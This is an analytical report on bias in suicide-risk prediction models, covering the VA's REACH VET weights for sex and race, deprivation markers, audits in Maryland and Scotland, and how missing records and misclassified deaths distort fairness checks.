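Being male counted for slightly less than a recent diagnosis of depression and about twice as much as a substance use disorder. Race counted for more than sex. The model had one weight for white patients (0.58) and another for non-white patients (−0.12), presumably measured against patients with no race on record. It had no separate term for white men and just added the weights for race and sex, so a white woman scored higher than a non-white man with the same record.

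Together, the weights for being white and being male could raise a patient's score as much as a suicide attempt. A white man's predicted odds were 3.2 times those of a non-white woman with an otherwise identical record, while an attempt in the past month multiplied a patient's odds by 3.0. In practice, a woman who attempts suicide often then has emergency visits and a psychiatric admission, which would raise her score further.

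The weights do not show how strongly each predictor is linked to suicide by itself. Homelessness had a negative weight, yet flagged patients used homelessness services more than the average patient did. Other predictors, such as psychiatric admissions, already accounted for much of their risk.

### The investigation and the VA's reply

Disabled American Veterans, a veterans' charity, criticised the model in a report in March 2024. Two months later, *Artificial Intelligence*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project, brought the issue to wider attention. It reported that the model favoured white men and gave preference to divorced and widowed men but to no group of women.

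The investigation also reported that the model left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both linked to suicide among women veterans. Military sexual trauma is the VA's term for sexual assault or harassment during military service (Hein, 2024, *Predictors of non-fatal suicide attempts among Veterans Health Administration*). The VA asks every patient about it, and about one in three women and one in fifty men report it. The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*, a longer version of the story, added that the model also left out whether veterans were LGBTQ+, although VA researchers had found that transgender veterans died by suicide at twice the rate of others.

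Miller replied that the VA had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, but had left it out because it was not among the most powerful predictors. Being a man, especially a white man, predicted suicide better. He added that divorce and the death of a spouse were predictive for men but not for women. Later that year, Nextgov/FCW's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* reported a VA official's denial that the model prioritised men. The official said it prioritised only those at highest risk, but acknowledged that "being male does have a positive value".

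The terms for divorced and widowed men drew much of the criticism but had little effect, far less than the general weight for being male. Being divorced raised a man's predicted odds by about 9%, and being widowed by about 3%. The model also gave divorced and widowed women higher scores than married women, because marriage lowered the score for both sexes.

### Testing the claim that the model ranks by risk

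The VA is right that removing the weight for sex would not make the model neutral. If men die by suicide more often than women with otherwise identical records, a model without that weight will underestimate men's risk and overestimate women's. With the weight, however, the model will tend to miss a larger share of the women who die by suicide, as described earlier.

*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports that women made up 2,852 (7.0%) of the 40,816 patients who entered the flagged group between March 2017 and December 2018. By 2024, more than 800,000 women were using VA services, about 9% of the 9 million people the VA says it serves, or about 12% of the 7 million whose records the model covers. These figures roughly imply that a man was between 1.3 and 1.8 times as likely as a woman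 to be flagged. The true ratio for 2017–18 was probably lower, since women were a smaller share of patients then.

The model therefore failed demographic parity. But women received at least as many flags per death as men if male patients died by suicide at least 1.8 times as often as female patients. That ratio was 2.4 at the mental health visits in seven other American health systems described earlier. Relative to deaths, the model probably did not flag too few women, though it may have flagged the wrong ones.

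The gap is also smaller than the weight for sex alone would produce. If scores followed the same bell curve in men and women apart from that weight, with a spread that matched the model's sensitivity, men would be about four times as likely as women to reach the top 0.1%. The observed ratio is much lower, so women must have had more of the other predictors, such as depression or earlier attempts.

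The VA's argument is weaker on whether the weights were still correct. The programme fixed them in 2017, and the first version of the model used data from 2009 to 2011. Between 2020 and 2021, the age-adjusted suicide rate rose by 24.1% among women veterans and by 6.3% among men. If that change had lasted and applied equally to VA patients, the correct weight for being male would have fallen by about 0.15, a third of its value. A single year's change may be partly chance, because far fewer women than men die by suicide. But if the change is real, a model with fixed weights cannot adjust to it.

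The VA told Nextgov/FCW that it had tested the original model to ensure it estimated risk fairly across demographic groups, but the article gives no results. The department declined to give The Fuller Project data on flagged patients without a formal freedom of information request.

### What leaving out a predictor can do

A model that omits a risk factor common among women can still predict the right number of deaths among women, because the weight for sex corrects their average predicted risk. But its predictions will be too low for women with the risk factor and too high for women without it, so it will be worse at identifying which women are at risk.

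A factor can matter a great deal for women and still look unimportant to the developers, because the regression keeps predictors that improve its fit to all the deaths in the data, and most of those deaths are men's. A better test would use women's records alone, or an interaction term between sex and trauma. Miller does not say in the published remarks whether the VA tried either.

Under-reporting makes the problem worse. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, a Military.com article, reports that anonymous surveys suggest more than two in three women veterans have experienced military sexual trauma, twice the share who report it to the VA. The table assumes that exactly two thirds have experienced it, that half of them report it, and that it doubles their suicide risk whether they report it or not. It gives each group's risk as a multiple of the risk of women without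 such trauma.

| Group (a third of women each) | True risk | Predicted without the variable | Predicted with the variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma, reported | 2.0 | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| Trauma, not reported | 2.0 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| No trauma | 1.0 | 1.67 | 1.5 |

In the VA's records, women who reported trauma would appear to have only 1.33 times the risk of other women (2.0 against 1.5), although trauma doubles the risk. Developers could easily discard a predictor that looks this weak. Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans argued that under-reporting is a poor reason to leave trauma out, because the model then also misses the women who did report it. The example supports her, since including trauma corrects the prediction for those women. But it makes the prediction worse for women who experienced trauma and did not report it, because the model then gives them the same prediction as women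 with no trauma.

The gain for women who report would also be modest, at 0.18 in log-odds, less than half the weight for being male. But at such a high threshold, even a small increase can move a noticeable number of people into the flagged group.

The VA's best defence is that the model may already capture much of the effect of trauma through depression diagnoses, prescriptions and psychiatric care. Something similar happened with veterans who had been in jail, in prison or before the courts. The original model had no predictor for legal involvement, yet Harris and colleagues found that these veterans were 0.8% of patients and 11.8% of those it flagged. Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, then refitted the model to predict attempts and deaths together. Adding a marker for legal involvement made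 no difference. Fitting the model to these veterans alone reduced the share of cases missed from 55.1% to 52.7%, which could be due to chance.

That result may not apply to sexual trauma. Veterans in legal trouble often have many recorded problems, but a woman who has avoided psychiatric care since an assault may have few. The direct test would compare predicted and actual deaths among women who reported trauma, though it would need several years of data because there are so few deaths.

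### REACH VET 2.0

By autumn 2024 the VA was revising the model. It told Nextgov/FCW that it was considering military sexual trauma, intimate partner violence and conditions such as pregnancy and endometriosis. On 25 September 2024 Jon Tester, then chair of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that would have required the VA to include "risk factors weighted for women", among them sexual trauma and partner violence. Adding such variables does not guarantee that the model will miss fewer women, since a new variable may receive a very small weight.

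The VA began using REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. The new version added military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as predictors and removed race and ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarises a 2026 paper on the model. The developers combined several prediction methods, using 650 predictors and data from 2016 to 2019 on more than 7 million veterans.

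Sex was probably kept as a predictor, since the summary lists demographic facts among the predictors and Military.com lists only race and ethnicity as removed, though neither source states this directly. A model that combines several methods has no single weight for being male to compare with the old 0.46. The data end before the sharp rise in women's suicide rate between 2020 and 2021.

The laboratory's summary describes the new model's performance as "equitable" across demographic groups but gives no figures for women. Women received 7.0% of flags in 2017–18, but these accounts do not give the equivalent share for the new model, or the sensitivity for women under either version.

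There is more evidence about race under the old model. In *Characterizing Veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high-suicide-risk*, Levis, Dimambro and colleagues (2024) studied 4,810 VA patients who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018. The model had placed 10.1% of the white patients among them in the top 1% of risk, compared with 7.2% of the Native American or Pacific Islander patients and 5.9% of the Black patients. Removing race as a predictor should narrow these gaps somewhat, unless the new model's area-level predictors partly act as proxies for race.

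Congress has continued to support the programme. The funding law for fiscal year 2026 encourages the VA to use predictive models and provides $698 million for suicide prevention. At a hearing in September 2025, VA officials said the programme had identified more than 130,000 veterans, and Representative Nikki Budzinski pressed them to promise that AI would not replace human staff in suicide prevention. The VA counted 6,488 veterans who died by suicide in 2024, slightly fewer than the year before, according to Slayton (2026), in *Suicide rate among military veterans sees little change, VA data shows*.

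### Whether a flag helps

Patients who aren't flagged lose out only if being flagged helps. To test whether it does, McCarthy and colleagues compared flagged patients with those just below the threshold, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%. They then made the same comparison for 2014–15, before the programme existed, by calculating who would have been flagged. Comparing patients only before and after a flag would have exaggerated the benefit, because the model tends to flag people during a crisis and many would improve anyway.

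The table shows how the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt changed from the six months before they entered the group to the six months after.

| Period | Top 0.1% | Just below the threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme (2017–18) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Before the programme (2014–15) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |

Documented suicide attempts fell by 2 percentage points more with the programme than without it. After adjustment for age and sex, the difference was 5 points, with a confidence interval of 3 to 6. The programme probably reduced documented attempts, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Flagged patients also completed more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions.

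The researchers detected no change in suicide deaths. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed more patients for longer and also detected no change. After 24 months, the estimated suicide rate was 0.92 times what it would have been without the programme, with a confidence interval of 0.68 to 1.24. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter. Detecting a 10% change over one year would take about 1.4 million patients.

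Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may work less well for men, because men make up a larger share of people who die by suicide than of people who survive an attempt. If they are right, ranking patients by their risk of death gives most of the help to men, who benefit less from it, and flagging more women could prevent more attempts. Both evaluations adjusted for sex, but their main results combine men and women. A separate estimate for women is feasible. If attempts varied as much among women as among all patients, the numbers in the 2021 evaluation would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 5-point fall in attempts but not a 2-point one.

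## Income, insurance and neighbourhood deprivation as predictors

Hospitals seldom record what a patient earns, so developers who want a model to account for poverty use deprivation markers instead. Some of these, such as unemployment or type of insurance, describe the patient, while others, such as average neighbourhood income, describe the area where the patient lives. Area markers are easier to obtain because they require only an address, but they are inaccurate for many individuals.

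### What the markers record

Some tools include direct questions about the patient's circumstances. OxMIS, an Oxford risk calculator for people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders or bipolar disorder, includes questions about the patient's highest level of education and whether they receive benefits.

American models more often use insurance type, taken from billing data. Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, is a fairly direct sign of poverty. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, and younger patients who have it usually have a disability. A model that merges the two into "public insurance" therefore mixes poverty with age and disability.

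American clinicians can also record social needs such as homelessness or unemployment with "Z codes", which belong to the same coding system as diagnoses, but they rarely do. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (Yang, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found about 90 times as many social factors in clinicians' notes as in coded data. A missing code is therefore weak evidence that a patient has no such need.

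Area markers range from a single statistic, such as median household income, to an index that combines several. The Social Deprivation Index covers income, education, employment, housing, household characteristics and transport for each ZIP code area. *Effects of social deprivation on risk factors* (2023) applies it to Americans with commercial insurance, who tend to have higher incomes than people with public insurance or none. Because these patients all have the same type of insurance, insurance type cannot separate richer patients from poorer ones, but an area index may. The Area Deprivation Index, which Yang and colleagues used, ranks census block groups, which are much smaller than ZIP code areas.

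### From an address to an area score

Software matches the address in a patient's health record to a census area or ZIP code area, then looks up that area's published statistics or its rank on a deprivation index. The developer assigns this value to the patient or turns it into a yes-or-no predictor, such as "lives in the most deprived fifth of areas". Every patient in the area gets the same value, whatever their own income.

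Suppose that 20,000 of 100,000 patients live in deprived areas, and that 35% of patients in those areas are poor, compared with 10% elsewhere. More than half of the poor patients (8,000 of 15,000) would then live outside the deprived areas, and 13,000 of the 20,000 patients in deprived areas would not be poor.

Suppose also that being poor doubles a patient's risk of a suicide attempt and that the area itself has no effect. Assume that the rest of the health record looks the same in all four groups and gives an AUC of 0.82 within each, with bell-shaped scores as in the earlier examples. The table shows the share of each group that a model would flag at a top-5% threshold.

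| Group | People | True risk | Flagged, no marker | Flagged, area marker | Flagged, personal marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, deprived area | 7,000 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.4% | 11.1% |
| Not poor, deprived area | 13,000 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Poor, other area | 8,000 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 11.1% |
| Not poor, other area | 72,000 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 3.9% |

With the area marker, the model flags people who are not poor but live in deprived areas more often than poor people who live elsewhere, although the poor people have twice the risk. The model flags 209 of the 575 patients who will attempt suicide whether or not it uses the area marker, and 216 if it uses a marker for personal poverty.

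An audit that compared areas would not reveal the problem, because the model's average predicted risks are correct for both deprived areas (0.675%) and other areas (0.55%). An auditor would need to know which patients are poor to find the errors. The area marker would predict risk better if living in a deprived area itself raised risk, for instance because local services are worse.

Area scores may be especially poor measures of individual deprivation in rural areas. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) used a Scottish index that ranks small areas by deprivation. Among the 4.3 million people in its data, 24.9% of those with urban postcodes lived in the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with 4.5% of those with rural postcodes and 2.1% of islanders. Part of this gap may reflect real differences in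 deprivation, but richer and poorer households often live side by side in rural areas, and the area's average then hides the poorer ones.

### The Mental Health Research Network's social predictors

*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes the Mental Health Research Network's models, which used LASSO to select predictors from 149 yes-or-no indicators and 164 interaction terms. The candidates included type of insurance, neighbourhood income and neighbourhood education. LASSO kept 94 predictors of suicide attempts after mental health visits and 102 after primary care visits. For suicide deaths, it kept 43 and 29 respectively.

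The article lists the 15 clinical predictors with the largest positive weights in each model. The list leaves out demographic and social predictors, including deprivation markers. Those predictors' weights are in the online supplement and a public code repository, so a clinician who reads only the article cannot tell whether living in a poor neighbourhood raises a patient's score, lowers it or makes no difference.

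Neighbourhood data may add little to the attempt model's predictions. At the top-5% threshold, its sensitivity was 43.7% in the original data and 41.3% in the Northern California test described earlier, which left out neighbourhood data. The test also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

The insurance data have a larger gap because Simon and colleagues included only people insured by the health systems' own plans, so the models had no data on uninsured people. Medicaid covered only 3% of the mental health visits, while employer and other group plans covered 76%. If Medicaid patients had average risk, about 700 of their visits in the test data preceded a suicide attempt, enough for a good estimate of sensitivity, but only about 27 preceded a suicide death.

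The researchers acknowledge that health records lack data on job loss, bereavement and relationship breakdown, which they expect would improve the predictions. A neighbourhood's median income cannot replace this data, because it hardly changes when one resident loses a job.

### The Maryland audit

Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning in suicide risk*, tested whether models miss more suicides among people with a coded social need or among those without one. They compared 1,944 people in Maryland who died by suicide between 2017 and 2020 with three groups: 45,585 people who died in other ways, 846,542 living hospital patients, and 844,331 living people with commercial insurance claims. For each comparison they built five models, using logistic regression, elastic net, random forest, a neural network and XGBoost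 (a form of gradient boosting).

XGBoost gave the best results against the two living groups. When it flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, it had a sensitivity of 50% and a PPV of 94% in the hospital data, and a sensitivity of 47% and a PPV of 86% in the claims data. Health systems should not expect PPVs this high, because the researchers kept every eligible suicide death but only a sample of living people, which made the suicide rate in the hospital data about 16 times that of the general population.

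The way the researchers assembled the records may also have improved the models' scores. Suicidal thoughts or an earlier attempt appeared in the records of 22.5% of the people who died by suicide, 2.5% of the living hospital patients and only 0.02% of the living people with claims. The people who died could have records from hospitals, insurers or both, while the living people in the claims group had only claims. A model can therefore score well partly by detecting which source a record came from.

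The researchers measured fairness as the difference in sensitivity between two groups and counted any difference between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair. The table gives the range of differences across the three comparisons.

| Patients with the characteristic, compared with the rest | Models covered | Difference in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Male | XGBoost | −0.032 to 0.020 |
| White | XGBoost | −0.086 to 0.013 |
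| Under 65 | XGBoost | −0.203 to −0.066 |
| At least one coded social need | All five | −0.398 to 0.044 |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | All five | −0.557 to −0.020 |
| At least one outpatient visit | All five | −0.583 to 0.248 |

The paper's abstract reports no bias by age, sex or race, but the range for age goes well outside the researchers' own limit. The small differences by sex can't be compared directly with the large ones by social need, because the range for sex covers one model and the range for social need covers five. The neural network and the random forest were among the least fair by social need.

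The small differences by sex partly result from low sensitivity. XGBoost flagged only 6.4% of suicide deaths in the comparison with people who died in other ways, so the difference between the sexes could be well within the limit even if the ratio was far from 1.

### Who the Maryland models missed

Where these differences are negative, sensitivity was probably higher in patients with the characteristic, although one sentence in the paper's results suggests the opposite. By the usual convention, the difference is the sensitivity in the comparison group minus the sensitivity in the group with the characteristic. The paper describes the negative values for age as favouring younger people, which fits this convention, and its discussion says that prediction was generally better for patients with a coded need.

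A companion paper by Kitchen and colleagues supports this reading. A regression built on hospital patients with a coded social need had a sensitivity of 36.1%, compared with 14.0% for one built on all hospital patients. The value of −0.398 therefore means that, among people who died by suicide, the model flagged a much larger share of those with a coded need than of those without. The shares might have been 60% and 20%, for example.

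Using a single threshold explains some of this gap, because it gives higher sensitivity in groups with a higher base rate, as it did for men in the earlier example. In the companion paper's hospital data, sensitivity and the suicide rate had a correlation of 0.94 across groups of patients. Coded needs were also among the candidate predictors, so a code could raise a patient's score directly.

The third, more worrying explanation is that patients with codes tend to have fuller records for a model to use, because a patient gets a code only after seeing a clinician who asks about the problem and writes it down. Kitchen and colleagues suggest that the models work less well for people who use little health care or cannot get it. About a third of the people who died by suicide had had no recorded contact for more than a year.

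Patients without a code therefore include both people with no social needs and people whose needs nobody recorded. The audit cannot separate these groups, so it does not show that the models favour the poor. The models may well miss the poorest people most often. The researchers warn that, because they relied on codes, they cannot be sure they avoided bias against people who are uninsured or have little access to care.

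### Adding social factors to a veterans' model

Yang and colleagues tested what social factors add to predictions of suicide within 180 days of psychiatric discharge. They used 414,043 psychiatric hospitalisations of American veterans between 2017 and mid-2019, training the models on the earliest 70% of discharges and testing them on the rest.

The researchers compared an ensemble, which combines several standard methods, with TransformEHR, a neural network that processes the health record as a sequence of events. They started with diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions, then added other predictors, including demographic facts such as the patient's own income. Language software searched clinicians' notes for nine social factors, including financial insecurity, unstable housing and barriers to care.

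| Predictors | AUC, ensemble | AUC, TransformEHR |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions | 0.560 | 0.611 |
| Same, plus demographic facts | 0.567 | 0.621 |
| Same, plus demographic facts and Area Deprivation Index | 0.585 | 0.637 |
| Same, plus demographic facts and coded social factors | 0.575 | 0.629 |
| Same, plus demographic facts, coded social factors and social factors from notes | 0.585 | 0.639 |
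| All of these, with symptoms and pain from notes | 0.587 | 0.640 |
| All of these, with the Area Deprivation Index too | 0.584 | 0.638 |

The area index improved the predictions about as much as the codes and notes did together, but adding it to a model that already had the codes and notes made no improvement. One would expect this if the index mostly stands in for personal hardship that the record has missed. The differences are small, though, and results varied by about half a point (0.005) between runs.

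The social factors raised accuracy for both sexes but barely changed the gap between them.

| Model | | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Without social factors | 0.566 | 0.494 | 0.072 |
| Ensemble | With social factors | 0.592 | 0.525 | 0.067 |
| TransformEHR | Without social factors | 0.616 | 0.556 | 0.060 |
| TransformEHR | With social factors | 0.645 | 0.586 | 0.059 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that social factors improved fairness, because women's AUC rose by a larger percentage than men's (6.3% against 4.7% in the ensemble). Much of that difference arises because women started from a lower AUC. Without social factors, the ensemble was no better than guessing for women.

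The data also contain too few women to detect such small changes. Only 8% of the patients were women, and the published suicide rate implies that about 226 of the hospitalisations in the test data preceded a suicide. If women died by suicide at the same rate as men, about 18 of those hospitalisations were of women. An AUC calculated from 18 cases has a margin of error of about ±0.13. The paper's intervals are much narrower, probably because they measure how results vary between training runs rather than between patients.

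The AUCs also conflict with other results in the paper. For the same 180-day period, TransformEHR reportedly ranked 45% of the hospitalisations that preceded a suicide in the top 5% of scores, 79% in the top 10%, and 91% in the top 20%. A model with these results must have an AUC of at least 0.83, but the reported AUC is 0.64. One set of figures must be wrong or describe something different, so the size of the improvement from social factors is uncertain.

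The improvement, if real, is modest given how strongly social hardship is associated with suicidal behaviour. Yang and colleagues cite a study of veterans in which each additional type of coded hardship raised the odds by 49%, after adjustment for psychiatric diagnoses. They suggest that diagnoses already capture much of the information. For example, if a veteran becomes depressed after losing a job, the depression may already be on record, in which case the job loss adds little to the prediction.

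### Scotland's emergency admission score

The most detailed audit by deprivation is of SPARRA, a score that predicts the chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year rather than suicide risk. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of the population, and family doctors use it to plan care. The neighbourhood's deprivation rank is one of its predictors.

Thoma and colleagues compared people in the most deprived fifth of areas with people in the least deprived fifth. Those in the most deprived areas had higher scores, although they were almost four years younger on average. Adjusting for hospital visits and prescriptions reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. The researchers attribute the remaining difference to the direct effect of the deprivation rank on the score.

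The score was well calibrated in both groups, but its false positive rate was higher in the least deprived areas at every threshold. The researchers use "false positive rate" to mean the share of flagged people who were not admitted, which is 1 minus PPV. Good calibration does not guarantee equal PPV, and flagged people in affluent areas may have been closer to the threshold.

The audit's "false negative rate" also differed between the groups, but it is the share of unflagged people who were admitted or died, not the share of admissions that the score missed. These figures therefore do not show whether SPARRA is less sensitive in deprived areas.

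In the most deprived areas, "external" causes were markedly more common among people who were admitted or died despite a score below 10% than among all admissions. This category combines self-harm with accidents, assaults and complications of treatment, so the share due to self-harm is unknown. But the finding suggests that a general health record gives little warning of such events in poor areas.

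Thoma and colleagues argue against changing the score to make its error rates equal. They say that a doctor who wants to find the people most likely to be admitted should use one threshold for everyone, and that equalising the errors would make the score less accurate with no obvious benefit to public health. This argument is sound for outcomes that hospitals record reliably, but it is weaker for suicide attempts, because a model can look well calibrated in deprived areas if clinicians there record fewer of the attempts that occur.

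### How seldom developers report errors by deprivation

Developers of suicide models rarely publish error rates by deprivation, even when they use deprivation markers as predictors. Simon and colleagues report consistent performance across health systems, ages and sexes, but their article gives no results by insurance or neighbourhood income, although both were in their data. Yang and colleagues had each veteran's income and area rank but compared groups only by sex, race and age. They name socioeconomic status as a question for future work. Kitchen and colleagues report differences in sensitivity by coded social need, but not by income, insurance or neighbourhood.

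Researchers could easily measure sensitivity by neighbourhood income in the larger datasets. Simon and colleagues' test data included more than 22,000 mental health visits that preceded a suicide attempt, enough for a precise estimate in each fifth of neighbourhoods by income. Estimates from the veterans' data would be much less precise. If each fifth had 45 hospitalisations before a suicide, a measured sensitivity of 40% would have a confidence interval of 27% to 55%.

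### A real risk or a label for poverty

The argument for deprivation markers is that poorer people are at higher risk. As with sex, a model that leaves out a real difference in risk will underestimate the risk of the higher-risk group. Yang and colleagues cite *Social Vulnerability and Risk of Suicide in US Adults, 2016–2020* (Liu, Morin and colleagues, 2023), which found that suicide rates were nearly twice as high in the most socially vulnerable American counties as in the least vulnerable. Liu and colleagues also describe earlier research that linked area deprivation and lack of insurance to higher suicide risk.

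These comparisons are between counties, however, which may differ in many ways besides poverty. They do not show how much poverty raises an individual's risk, or how much a socioeconomic marker would improve a model that already includes the patient's diagnoses. The study of coded hardship among veterans is better evidence because it measured individuals and adjusted for psychiatric diagnoses.

The argument against using these markers is that they turn a person's circumstances into a personal risk label. A clinician who sees a flag will usually offer psychiatric care, when the patient may need money or a home. An area marker also assigns people a risk based on who their neighbours are, and patients cannot lower that score by getting better. In the constructed example, a person in a deprived area is almost 40% more likely to be flagged than someone elsewhere with the same record, whether or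 not either of them is poor.

The objection is strongest against area markers and weakest against needs that a clinician has confirmed with the patient. Staff can judge what kind of help to offer from a recorded eviction, but not from a low neighbourhood income. The veterans' results, despite their problems, also suggest that an area index adds little once a model has information about the patient's own hardship. However, the Maryland results suggest that a model that relies on coded needs may direct help to people whose hardship has already been noticed and miss others whose hardship is unrecorded.

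## Missing records and misrecorded outcomes

A model that uses no social information can still miss more people in one group than in another. Its predictors come from what clinicians have written about each patient, and clinicians write less about patients they seldom see. The model also learns from recorded suicides and attempts, and these records are less complete for some groups.

### Thin records

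In the Maryland models, Kitchen and colleagues generally coded a yes-or-no predictor as zero when the record had no entry for it. A zero for depression could therefore mean that a clinician had ruled it out or that nobody had asked about it.

Missing records can lower the risk predicted by the Mental Health Research Network's primary care model of suicide attempts. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* lists some of the model's largest weights: 1.72 for a depression diagnosis in the past five years, 1.67 for a suicide attempt in that period, and −1.00 if the record has both. Together these multiply a patient's predicted odds by about 11. A patient who had depression and attempted suicide but never told a doctor gets none of that increase, so, for example, a predicted risk that should be 2% would be about 0.2%.

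In the Maryland data, 34.5% of people who died by suicide had no recorded clinical encounter in their last 12 months, although another figure in Kitchen and colleagues' paper implies about 30%. The data covered only hospitals and commercial insurers, so a Medicaid patient's visits to a family doctor would not appear. Some of the people with no recorded encounter may therefore have received care.

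Even people who see doctors can appear low-risk in their records. In other American research, cited by Josselyn and colleagues, most people who died by suicide had received health care in the year before, but half had no mental health diagnosis.

Scattered care has a similar effect. A patient who uses two unconnected hospitals has an incomplete record at each, and each hospital's model scores the patient from that hospital's record alone. Even Maryland's statewide database could not reliably link living people's hospital records to their insurance claims.

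Evidence that poorer patients have less complete records comes from research on asthma. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026), a review of 17 American studies, summarises work by Juhn and colleagues (2022) on models for children with asthma at one site. Records were missing for 41% of children of lower socioeconomic status and 24% of those of higher status, though "missing" may mean gaps in a record rather than no record at all. The balanced error rate, the average of the false negative and false positive rates, was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for the rest. Razzano attributes the difference to the gaps in the data, but poorer children's asthma may also be harder to predict for other reasons.

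A model that scores visits cannot flag anyone who does not come in. In the American Indian study, 18 of 36 people who died by suicide had no visit in their last 90 days at which staff could realistically have addressed the risk. Sensitivity calculated from visits leaves these people out, so it overstates the share of all suicides that a model could help prevent.

### Suicides recorded as something else

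Label bias occurs when the outcome is recorded unevenly between groups. It can affect even data on deaths, because coroners and medical examiners record some suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. Meda, Angelozzi and colleagues estimate in *How many people die by suicide each year?* (2025) that official figures miss 17.9% of suicides worldwide and 11.5% in the countries with the best data.

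Several studies in the review found that official figures missed a larger share of suicides in some groups than in others. In Poland, they missed 32% to 35% of women's suicides and 25% to 29% of men's. In California between 1966 and 1990, the estimated shares missed were 14.9% for Black people and 3.3% for White people. But after experts re-examined 1,800 deaths in Norway, Sweden and Denmark, the researchers concluded that correcting the records would barely change the suicide rates.

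Class may also affect how suicides are recorded. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification*, a 2010 study by Ian Rockett and others, covered 105,946 American deaths that officials had recorded as suicides or as injuries of undetermined intent. The odds of an undetermined ruling were 1.82 times as high for people with no more than eight years of schooling as for the better educated. Compared with White people, the odds were 2.38 times as high for Black people and 1.17 times as high for Hispanic people. These ratios measure only the potential for error, because a group with many accidental drug deaths can have more undetermined rulings even if officials classify every suicide correctly.

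Sparse medical records can cause suicides to be misclassified. Scientific American's *Suicides among Black People May Be Vastly Undercounted* reports that medical examiners have less information when a Black person dies, partly because people without access to mental health care have no diagnosis or earlier attempt on file. The same missing information can therefore lower a person's risk score in life and later keep their death out of the data used to train the next model.

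*Using Natural Language Processing to Improve Suicide Classification Requires Consideration of Race* describes software trained on investigators' reports from 37 states to find suicides among undetermined deaths. When trained on all races together, the software classed fewer than half of these deaths as suicides. When it was trained separately for each race, the estimated suicide rate for Black people was comparable to the usual rate for White people. The method may overcount suicides because the only other deaths in its training examples were homicides, and accidental drug deaths may resemble suicides more than homicides do.

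Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial suicide risk prediction in the State of Maryland*, counted 21.4 undetermined deaths a year per 100,000 Maryland residents between 2012 and 2020, compared with 9.3 suicides. After adjustment for other area characteristics, neighbourhoods short of primary care had a 14% higher rate of undetermined deaths than other neighbourhoods, but a 16% lower suicide rate. Some Baltimore neighbourhoods had unusually many undetermined deaths but not unusually many suicides.

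Most of these deaths may well be accidents. But Nora Volkow of the National Institute on Drug Abuse told Scientific American that at least 15% of drug deaths ruled undetermined are probably suicides. If that held for all of Maryland's undetermined deaths, the state's true suicide rate would be about a third higher than the recorded one, and much of the increase would be in deprived areas.

The way officials classify deaths also changes. News From The States reports that undetermined rulings fell from 19% of Maryland's autopsies in 2023 to 14% in 2024, so a model trained on older deaths may have learned from deaths classified under different rules.

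### Attempts that nobody codes

There is little direct evidence on how often suicide attempts go uncoded in different groups, because attempts missing from health records can't be counted from those records. Coding errors can also add false cases. For example, the Barwon outcome codes could produce false cases among people sleeping rough.

In the American Indian study, attempts could be missing from the records in two ways. Some patients' records lacked the code for the first visit after an attempt, so the researchers had to widen the usual definition of an attempt. Patients without insurance were 28.9% of all patients but only 4.8% of those with a recorded attempt or suicide. They may have been at lower risk, but some may have come only once, perhaps for a vaccination, and gone elsewhere after an attempt.

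### How under-recording hides itself

A constructed example shows why an audit may miss label bias. Suppose groups A and B each have 100,000 people, and 1% of each group will attempt suicide. Clinicians record every attempt in group A but only a random half of those in group B. The rest of the health record is equally informative in both groups, with an AUC of 0.82 and bell-shaped scores as in the earlier examples.

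If inputs such as addresses or prescribing patterns distinguish the groups, the model will predict half as much risk for people in group B as for similar people in group A. The table shows the results at a threshold of 3%.

| | Group A | Group B, as recorded | Group B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Average predicted risk | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Rate of attempts | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
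| People flagged | 6,880 | 2,120 | 2,120 |
| Attempts missed | 586 | 391 | 781 |
| Sensitivity | 41% | 22% | 22% |
| PPV | 6.0% | 5.2% | 10.3% |

An auditor would find perfect calibration in both groups and similar PPVs. Sensitivity is lower in group B, but the auditor might accept this because a single threshold normally gives lower sensitivity when the base rate is lower. The auditor would also count fewer missed attempts in group B than in group A, although group B really has about 200 more. A person in group B needs a true risk of 6% to be flagged, twice the 3% needed in group A.

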